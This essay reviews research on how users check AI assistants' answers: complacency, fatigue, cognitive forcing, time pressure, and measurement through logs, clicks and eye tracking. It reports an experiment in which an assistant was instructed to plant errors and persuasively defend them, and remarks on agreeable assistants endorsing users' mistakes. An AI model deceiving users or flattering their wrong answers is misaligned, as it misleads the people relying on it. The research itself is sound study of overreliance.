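Psychologists studied this problem with other machines long before AI assistants existed. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: when a machine takes over routine work, people become its supervisors but lose the experience they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers used "complacency" for the tendency to monitor automation less once it has proved reliable, and Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on it in 2010. Trattner also cites a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues, in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard that it could fail.

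The word "complacency" implies that people monitor too little, but watching a reliable machine less closely may be sensible. To call it a mistake, one has to know how much harm the errors do and how often closer monitoring would have caught them.

Users of AI assistants describe the same change. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users about times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. One examined the assistant's work at first but later stopped, explaining, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked only whether the finished program ran.

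The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task and visibly failed the automatic tests on another. On the third, it contained a silent defect, an error the tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

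They had seldom skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required tests, but often it couldn't have revealed the problem. On one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, would probably have turned up nothing. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error at once, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects in other ways.)

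A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The office worker in the example would keep checking for about five more right answers after noticing an error, so a drop after a single success looks more like alertness wearing off than a revised estimate of reliability.

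Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that this result is fragile. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the silent defects varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of them on one task and 75% on another. The gap remained after adjustment for difficulty, but over the whole experiment, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

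### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

If users check less as assistants improve, they may miss a larger share of the errors that remain. The table below shows what would happen if the office worker knew the assistant's true reliability and always followed the rule.

| Reliability | Worth checking? | Errors per 100 answers | Errors missed | Minutes lost to checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
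| 80% | Yes | 20 | 6 | 320 |
| 90% | No | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 95% | No | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 99% | No | 1 | 1 | 20 |

When reliability rises from 80% to 90%, the worker goes from missing 30% of the errors (six) to missing all of them (ten). Yet the worker is better off, having saved 200 minutes of checking. So a rise in missed errors doesn't by itself show that users have become careless.

Skipping the check is harder to justify if somebody else bears the loss, such as a colleague who relies on the spreadsheet, or if the rare errors are serious. Even at 99% reliability, a two-minute check is worthwhile when an error would waste more than about five hours.

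There is little direct evidence on whether real users behave this way with AI. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, Marcoccia and colleagues' was wrong nearly always, and the coding agent's first attempt was wrong on two tasks out of three. These experiments show that people miss many errors even when errors are common. None varied the error rate, so they can't show whether people miss a larger share when errors are rare.

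In Trattner's simulations, users checked less when the assistant seemed more reliable. They checked 57% of claims when the assistant erred as often as they had been warned it would, 40% when they got the same warning but it never erred, and 16% when it never erred and they got no warning. However, Trattner built this tendency into the model as an assumption, and he says clearly that the model's output is not evidence about real people. The best support for this tendency in real people comes from older research on automation, although watching a control panel for failures is a different task from judging a paragraph of fluent text.

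### Fatigue

Users can also check less because checking becomes more tiring, even if their opinion of the assistant stays the same. If tiredness doubled the effort of checking a formula from 2 minutes' worth to 4, the office worker would stop checking even while believing that one formula in five was wrong.

For *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an American industrial research laboratory to correct plans that a language model had drawn up for several AI agents. One task was to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, which meant looking up each book and calculating the average. Participants worked through eight such tasks in two sessions, which took between 70 and 171 minutes in total. Early on, they often recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but in the second half they rushed to finish and often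 accepted results that looked plausible.

The researchers call this a "trust-fatigue paradox", because trust appeared to rise as checking fell. On a seven-point scale, average trust went from 3.62 before the tasks to 5.54 afterwards. But the first figure measured trust in the accuracy of information from language models in general, and the second measured trust in two particular editing tools, which merged or split steps of a plan, so someone could easily give both ratings without having changed their mind. Seven of the 13 participants also used the version with these tools first, so they presumably rated the tools before the second half began.

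The decline in checking is more believable than the rise in trust, though the researchers observed it without reporting a count. They put the tasks in random order, so it's unlikely that the later ones needed less checking. The system's accuracy didn't justify less checking either, since about a third of participants' final answers were wrong. The study can't establish why checking fell, because by the later tasks participants were tired, in a hurry to finish, and more practiced.

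### Low stakes

In interviews, people often say that they check less when little depends on the answer. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* would not use AI output directly for high-priority work but accepted it more readily for other work. A participant in the coding experiment said that they put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. This is sensible, but it means that laboratory studies may underestimate how carefully people check when an error would hurt them.

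Experimental evidence on stakes is less clear. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they received incentives and feedback, but they always received both together, so the study can't isolate the effect of incentives. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They found no study that compared different kinds of content within one experiment, such as medical advice and something less risky. People may well examine medical answers more closely, but the reviewed studies don't establish this.

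The review by Blanchard and colleagues also shows that researchers rarely study checking itself. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. Of the 18 studies it tabulates, nearly all measured reliance, six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. Measures of reliance can't separate better checking from greater suspicion.

### Weak knowledge

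A user who knows little about a subject is less likely to find an error by checking, and so has less reason to check. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are only a rough guide to how well each group checked, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and because a programmer may notice a defect but lack the skill to fix it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

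People can get better at checking without checking more. After seeing how their first three programs had performed, participants fixed 51.4% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. They went beyond the required tests in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. One participant, who had failed a task without realising it, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. There was no group without feedback, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

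Relying on an assistant can also erode the knowledge that checking requires. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students, including one who used AI to write statistical code in R. After a period of heavy use, this student could no longer remember how to set up a data frame, R's basic table. The student then discovered that they had accepted a function from the assistant without noticing that it simply generated the results they had hoped to see. For someone in this position, h falls over time, because each skipped check makes the next one harder to do well and so less worth doing.

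A four-week study of news judgements offers some evidence of the same process. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to decide whether headlines with pictures were real or fake, discuss them with a chatbot, and then judge new ones alone. The chatbot improved accuracy by 21% while people used it. By the fourth week, though, their unaided accuracy on new headlines was 15.3% lower than at the start.

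According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, the researchers classed a fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. Roughly a quarter of all participants felt they were improving while their performance declined.

This is suggestive, but the main results are about accuracy, and people can get worse at spotting fake news without checking less. The study also had no comparison group, as Trattner points out, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. MIT News quotes one participant complaining that the chatbots taught them little about examining the images, but the participant doesn't mention having stopped trying.

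Passive acceptance also may not have been a mistake during the study. Before it began, Rani and colleagues removed the six items that their system had misclassified, so the chatbot should nearly always have been right about the rest. Participants who noticed its accuracy had little reason to second-guess it. Any harm from accepting its guidance would have appeared only later, when they had to judge without it.

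### Costly sources

The effort needed to check an answer depends partly on how the assistant presents it. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, perhaps because they neither make checking easier nor identify which answers need it. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

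Even an easy check seems pointless if the source looks authoritative. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's own chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The correct information was elsewhere on the same website, so checking would have taken little effort. But a customer who asks an airline about its own rules has unusually good reason to expect a right answer, and the tribunal held the airline responsible.

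When checking takes too much effort, users can also stop asking AI. One of the graduate students stopped using it to find research papers after it kept inventing them, because the student decided that identifying the real ones would take at least as long as searching without AI. Twenty-two of the 36 had abandoned AI for some tasks in this way while still using it for others. The amount of checking in their conversation logs could therefore fall over time just because they had stopped using AI for the tasks that needed the most checking.

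### Decision or habit?

Two users might each check every AI-written formula in January and none by June. One compared the time spent checking with the errors it caught and decided to stop, which is reasoned delegation. The other stopped without deciding to, after getting used to accepting answers that caused no trouble. Their checking records and their errors would look the same.

Several people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed fit the first description. One said they stayed in control and deliberately engaged less when a task did not deserve more effort. The user who would not use AI output directly for high-priority work was also weighing the possible consequences of an error. The graduate student who gave up on AI for finding papers reasoned the same way, but stopped using the assistant for that task rather than stop checking its answers.

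Other interviewees described lapses they hadn't noticed at the time. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another noticed the lapse only after the assistant cited an article that didn't exist. The student with the R code recognised what had happened only in retrospect, then used AI less and turned first to documentation and search engines. This reaction to failure was much more lasting than the coding experiment would suggest.

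Some accounts fit neither description well. One interviewee knew that they were accepting work without proper evaluation, thought it was bad, and called it "more of a discipline problem". This person had noticed the habit but seems to believe that checking would be worth the effort, so this isn't reasoned delegation. The user who became "mindless" once the assistant was doing a good job may have first decided that the work was safe to hand over and then stopped considering the question. A decision that was sensible at first could then persist after it stopped being justified, for instance when the user moved on to harder tasks.

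Interviews probably make delegation look more common than it is, because people can't report a lapse they never noticed. Of the 36 graduate students, 31 said they checked AI output against other sources, but the student who accepted the made-up function would have had no lapse to report until the graph failed to change. To distinguish delegation from lapses, an experimenter would have to change the stakes or the assistant's reliability and see who starts checking again.

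## Does making people slow down improve their checking?

If users accept wrong AI answers because they deliberate too little, prompting them to deliberate should make them accept fewer, and preventing deliberation should make them accept more. Researchers have tested both predictions. Most of the prompts they have tried use cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they decide so that they can't just go with the first answer that comes to mind. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a pause in which a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis.

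### Cognitive forcing

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos introduced cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that had few.

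In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared at once. The three forcing designs initially withheld it. In one, people had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.

| When the AI was wrong | Found the main source of carbohydrates | Repeated the AI's error | Made another error |
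|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | n/a | n/a |

Overreliance fell by 0.36 standard deviations and right answers rose by 0.66, both moderate effects. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably from one another.

People who copied fewer of the AI's errors may have thought harder about its suggestions. But they could also have avoided the errors by never clicking the button to see the suggestions, or by ignoring them after answering on their own.

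Users didn't much like the designs that forced them to slow down, and rated them as more complex. Across all the designs, people did worst on the AI's errors when using the designs they trusted and liked most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, connects this with a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

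Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thought, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among the half of participants who scored higher on this trait. In the lower-scoring half, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both halves got better at finding the source of the carbohydrates, from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the other, so the difference between them is less clear than the conclusion suggests. The higher-scoring half had also copied more of the AI's errors to begin with (77%, against 50%), because the others more often made mistakes of their own. Only the higher-scoring half trusted and liked the forcing designs reliably less.

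### Better checking or general distrust?

A fall in overreliance can mean that people check better or just that they have become more suspicious. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. If, after an intervention, the user still accepts 72 right answers but only 8 wrong ones, their checking has improved. If they instead accept 56 right answers and 11 wrong ones, overreliance has also fallen, but they reject 16 more right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, has barely changed. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure both how often users accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

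Forcing in the meal experiment seems to have done a bit of both. Over all the questions, people found the main source of carbohydrates 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, we can work out roughly how people did on those:

without forcing: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72%

with forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 67%

In every 100 questions, forcing gained about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. If we treat these results as acceptance rates, d′ is about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, so users became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and less willing to accept any answer. The five-point drop in accuracy where the AI was right is small enough to be chance, but without some such drop, overall accuracy should have risen by more than one point.

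Acceptance can also move a long way without any improvement in checking. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if it carried a supporting citation and 34% if it didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, they gave in 65% of the time with a citation and 8% without one. If the citations caused these differences, removing them would cut overreliance by far more than cognitive forcing did in the meal experiment, and nobody would be checking any better. (The questions on which the model had a citation to offer may have differed in other ways, too.)

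Making users more or less willing to accept answers may help those who are already too suspicious or too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a language model that showed an argument against its own answer when the user's trust was high and an argument for it when trust was low. Overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among the most trusting users, and the tendency to reject right answers fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among the least trusting. These figures cover only the mistake each group was prone to, so the trusting users may also have started to reject more right answers.

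Blanchard and colleagues describe a less encouraging experiment, which tested three interventions on users of language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the model when they should. Some participants also became more confident after relying on it badly. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that adding friction can change how much people rely on advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

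### Prompts for users of language models

Later forcing methods try to direct people's thinking as well as interrupt them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for instance a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

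Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively, but it differed reliably only from the "what if" prompt, and neither prompt differed reliably from having none. In the raw figures, people with the assumptions prompt missed the fewest errors and wrongly rejected the fewest sound plans, which suggests better checking. But in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, their odds of judging a plan correctly were less than half those of the control group. Because these results conflict, the experiment is weak evidence that the prompt helps. Users thought the "what if" prompt was more helpful, although the people who got it missed the most errors.

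Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, compared eight rhetorical patterns, or styles of advice. The 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice before settling on an answer. In one style, the advice simply stated the relevant evidence, and in another it set the evidence out as a step-by-step argument. In a Socratic style, the advice was a question. For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, the question was how Nike and ASICS were connected.

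Compared with stating the evidence, Socratic questions added 18.3 seconds per claim but produced no detectable gain in accuracy. The step-by-step argument added 11.7 seconds and raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Absurd advice, meant to make people suspicious, raised accuracy by about 18 points. Suspicion may not explain that gain, since the absurd advice often included the facts. For example, the advice on noble gases described them as generous and high-class but also mentioned that they are odourless and react little.

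People became more confident after every style of advice, including those that didn't help. Their favorite style surrounded the relevant fact with distracting context and produced no reliable gain. Sabouri and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory. They wrote most of the advice by hand and tested each style on only five claims, with a different set for each style, so some styles may have looked better because their claims were easier to settle. *Is That Clear?* (2026), however, cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer did help them spot flawed claims.

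A flaw in the answer can also prompt checking. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and that those who noticed signs of unreliability engaged more thoroughly with the answer. Conflict detection would explain this, since a contradiction gives the reader two claims that can't both be true. Unlike a 30-second delay, a contradiction also appears where there is an error to find, but a fluent wrong answer with a consistent explanation gives no such warning.

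### Taking time away

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite, putting people under time pressure, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its advice straight away, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was not the best medicine.

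In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown straight away was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people who had worked with timers stayed quick after the timers were removed, which may have hidden an effect. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without them.

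| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| No AI | n/a | n/a | 66% | 51% |

As predicted, time pressure clearly increased overreliance when people saw the advice first. Under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing the advice overrelied less than those who saw it first. Without time pressure, answering first made no detectable difference, which counts against the prediction that prompting people to deliberate helps. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that requiring an answer first added little because the puzzles were so unfamiliar that everyone had to deliberate anyway.

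Heavier reliance under time pressure could also be sensible. Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 70% (with half marks for second-best medicines), while people working alone under time pressure scored 51%. The additional overreliance lowered scores only slightly, because it was possible only on the 40% of puzzles where the advice was imperfect, it affected about seven puzzles in every 100 overall, and second-best answers still earned half marks. People who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle with the timer and 76 without, enough for about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16. They had been asked to treat as many patients as they could, so working faster helped.

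*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes a test of deadlines and financial penalties. About 300 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. They normally earned 50 cents for each correct judgement. For some reviews they earned it only if they answered within 30 seconds, and for others they also lost 80 cents for each mistake.

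Under the deadline, people who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong. They were also less likely to keep their own answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith think that hurried people relied on the AI more, and some participants said they did. But heavier reliance should have increased switches to the AI's right answers, so the people who saw explanations seem to have become worse at telling when to switch. Across all the groups, though, the statistical model showed a clear fall only in how often people kept their own right answers, which heavier reliance could explain.

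The deadline can't have directly prevented much thinking, since people usually took about 30 seconds without a timer. They took about 20 seconds with the timer on, so they seem to have rushed more than they needed to.

Other experiments fit the prediction less well. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers. Pathologists under time pressure relied on the AI a little more overall, but gave less weight to whether it agreed with them.

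### Time without thought, thought without knowledge

People may not use a delay to work through the problem. A shopper who has to wait 30 seconds before seeing the assistant's answer might work out 30% of $80, but might also keep thinking "20 and 30 make 50" or look at something else. People can skip a prompt just as easily. One participant in Sabouri and colleagues' study found the questions in the advice so frustrating that they stopped reading them and relied on the statement that came before.

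Trying harder may not make people much more accurate. Haduong and Smith's participants had to tell fake reviews from genuine ones, which people get right only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When mistakes cost money, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they were hardly any more accurate. Many looked for typos or bad grammar, which evidently doesn't help much. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, incentives and feedback helped a good deal, probably because many participants could solve the problems once they tried.

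The tasks on which cognitive forcing has worked also tend to be ones that people can check themselves. For example, people can see a heap of rice that the AI has missed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that giving only part of an explanation reduced overreliance in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. In both tasks, most of the information people needed was on the screen.

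A system can supply some of the missing knowledge by showing evidence before the answer, as Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) do in *VArify*, a tool for food scientists. But the evidence may have gaps too. When a user asked an earlier version why spinach is good for gout, the software found gout in its database but failed to look up spinach. It didn't flag the omission, so the user had to notice that a table was missing a row. After watching six people with food-science experience use the tool, Lee and colleagues concluded that users can't verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge; giving users more time doesn't change this.

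### When an early answer hardens

Asking people to answer first can also make them attached to their answer. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who had spent nearly a minute on a puzzle may have trusted their own solution more and so relied less on the AI. This protects them when the AI is wrong, but they may ignore a useful correction when it is right. Answering first may also suit some people better than others. In an exploratory analysis of hurried participants who saw a mix of formats, the half who relied most on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about equally well either way.

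A user who has already committed to an answer still sees an objection when an independent assistant disagrees. Buçinca and colleagues expected answering first to work partly because people would want to know why the AI had reached a different answer. An agreeable assistant that knows the user's answer endorses it instead of disagreeing.

A few chance agreements can be enough to make people rely on an AI. Ten of Haduong and Smith's participants said they came to rely on the AI after its first few answers matched their own. Since the AI was right only half the time, about one person in eight would see three matches in a row by luck, or about 37 people out of 300. An assistant that tends to agree with its users would produce such runs for nearly everyone.

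A shopper who works out "50%" and types it into the chat has therefore given the assistant something to agree with. If she writes it on paper instead and asks only for the total discount, a competent assistant will say 44%, which gives her a reason to redo the sum. The experiments with meals, aliens and hotel reviews used advice that did not depend on the user's answer, so they can't show how often asking users to answer first would backfire with an agreeable assistant.

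## What do response times, interaction logs and self-reports reveal about how someone checked?

### Response time

Suppose a shopper accepts the assistant's "yes" 14 seconds after sending the question about the coat. The shopper may have spent some of that time doing the sum, waiting for the reply, puzzling over its wording or looking up at a passing friend. Someone who responds quickly may still have checked. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* reports that experts read heart traces faster and more accurately than people with less training.

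Researchers can remove some of the time that has nothing to do with checking:

time left over = total time − time to generate the reply − time to read it − time to respond

If the assistant takes 3 seconds to reply with 24 words, the shopper reads them in 6 seconds at four words a second, and the final click takes 1 second, then 4 of the 14 seconds are left over. The result depends heavily on reading speed. At three words a second, only 2 seconds would be left, and at six words a second, 6 would be left. Measuring each person's speed is safer, for example by having them read similar replies and press a button when they finish. Even then, the formula subtracts too much reading time for users who skim.

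Many assistants display a reply word by word, so people read it as it appears. Subtracting both the display time and the reading time in full from the response time would therefore subtract the overlap twice. An experimenter could start the clock when the last word appears, but the user may already have begun to check by then.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, used timestamps to divide the time people spent on short tasks with GPT-4o. They counted the time up to the last prompt as prompting, the wait for the final reply as generation, and everything after it as processing the reply. Generation took 2.89 seconds on average. If someone asked a follow-up question, though, this method counts the time they spent reading and checking the first reply as prompting. More than 70% of the conversations had only one prompt and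 so avoid this problem. The researchers also left out wrong and careless answers, so we can learn little from their times about people who accepted an error.

A long response time can be a misleading sign of checking. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, participants had to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example, and they spent almost two minutes longer processing the reply than prompting. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that GPT-4o's replies to this question tended to be long and hard to understand. Participants may have spent some of the extra time checking, but they probably spent much of it working out what the assistant meant.

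Response times are more useful for comparing how the same person reacts to different replies, much as researchers compared the two versions of the marble problem. The replies must be similar in length and difficulty. Even then, if the person takes longer over wrong replies, that doesn't show whether they noticed the error intuitively or by working it out.

### Interaction logs

A log of clicks and keystrokes shows what people did with an answer as well as how long they took. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people an assistant that mixed plausible errors into its answers. Participants ranked 15 items by importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers gave the assistant a wrong ranking for the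 first task, 11 errors for the second and 20 for the third, and told it to defend these errors if a participant objected. A browser extension recorded scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and any pause of more than three seconds.

For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in a participant's final answer. For the survival items, they measured how much worse people's rankings were with the assistant than without it. They then split the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences of actions. They looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance and describe five patterns.

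| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
| Reading the task first | Article and trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page at the start, with pauses |
| Consulting the assistant | Survival items | Went back to its answer for each item | Looked at its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
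| Moving around the page | Article | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely and changed particular words |
| Hesitating before a prompt | Survival items | Paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat | Pattern absent |

Liu and colleagues associate copying whole paragraphs with System 1, but someone can read a paragraph carefully, decide that it is right and paste it unchanged, or paste it first and check it afterwards. Someone who edits the pasted text may only be improving the style. The log shows that people who copied more also kept more errors, but not how closely they had read what they copied.

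Nine people showed the hesitation pattern, which suggests that they doubted the assistant and still followed it. After a long pause, they typed and deleted text in the chat, and their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" That is a good objection to the claim that matches would be vital there, which the researchers give as an example of the assistant's false explanations. Someone who raises it has noticed that the claim conflicts with something they know. Yet these people ended up with high overreliance. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the assistant "and it convinced me".

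Liu and colleagues call this monitoring without control, meaning that people sensed a problem but didn't consult another source. At least some of these people seem to have been checking deliberately, since they raised objections. But they raised them with the same assistant that had made the mistake, and the researchers had told it to defend its answer. The outcome might have been different with an assistant that admitted errors.

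The evidence for this pattern is limited. It appeared in only one task, and the researchers gave each window the participant's overreliance score for the whole task, so the log can't show whether people went wrong on the same items that made them hesitate. People may also have paused because they were distracted, and they delete text when they are just rewording a question. The recorded questions and participants' own accounts make doubt a more likely explanation, but we could have inferred very little from the keystrokes alone.

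Outside the laboratory, researchers often have only the text of conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies to 489,283 answers from AI assistants. About three quarters of the replies were to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The researchers classed 28.7% of these as scrutiny, meaning that the user asked for evidence or confirmation or disputed the answer.

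People may have checked some of the other 71.3% of answers too, because a conversation doesn't show whether a user who raised no objection had checked. A shopper who does the sum on paper, finds that the assistant was right and asks about shoes would count as accepting the answer, just like one who never thought about it. If the shopper found an error and wrote "No, it's 44%", the reply would count as a challenge. A shopper who reads the "yes" and goes straight to the till doesn't appear in the data, because the researchers left out answers that received no reply.

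### Source clicks

In the American survey by Warren and colleagues, reviewing the assistant's sources was one of the most common ways people said they checked answers. But researchers who record clicks find that people seldom open the sources.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of some search pages. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

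The 1% figure probably understates how much people checked. Chapekis and colleagues looked only at the next page people visited and at the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the summaries in April, after the searches, so some may have cited different sources from the ones people saw. People who went to an ordinary search result might also have been checking the summary. Many people may have asked questions that didn't seem worth checking.

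The survey and the browsing data are compatible. Almost everyone surveyed said they verified answers some of the time, and a person who opens one source in every hundred answers could truthfully say that.

People also seldom open sources when their task is to judge whether an answer is right. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students hovered over references about 22% of the time with ChatGPT and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates for any of the systems. They must usually have judged the answers in some other way, such as by what they already knew or how plausible the answers sounded. But the sample was small, and a record of mouse movements can't show whether students read a reference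 without hovering over it.

Checking sources may also be a sign of distrust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some answers came with one or five citations, which were either relevant or picked at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%), and they trusted those answers less. They may have checked because they were suspicious, or become suspicious because the citation didn't look relevant. Overall, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random.

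In that experiment, a participant counted as having checked a citation if they held the mouse over its number until a web address appeared, which they could do without reading any of the source. Even someone who opens a page may glance at a familiar logo and close it, or see that the topic is right without looking for the claim. A click shows only that a person had the chance to compare an answer with its source. To find out whether they did, a researcher could plant a source that contradicts the answer and see whether people notice.

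Click rates are also hard to interpret when answers contain few links. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they analysed appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links.

### Eye movements

Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the evidence, which is especially useful when the evidence is an image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* studies people interpreting chest X-rays with the help of AI. The researchers argue that neither a person's final decision nor their stated trust in the AI can show whether they went back to the X-ray.

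*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that people comparing pairs of AI answers on a screen paid more attention, on average, to the early part of each answer. They may therefore miss an error near the end because they barely looked at it. The paper also reports that how closely the mouse followed the eyes depended on the length of the answer, so studies that record only the mouse may miss some of what people read.

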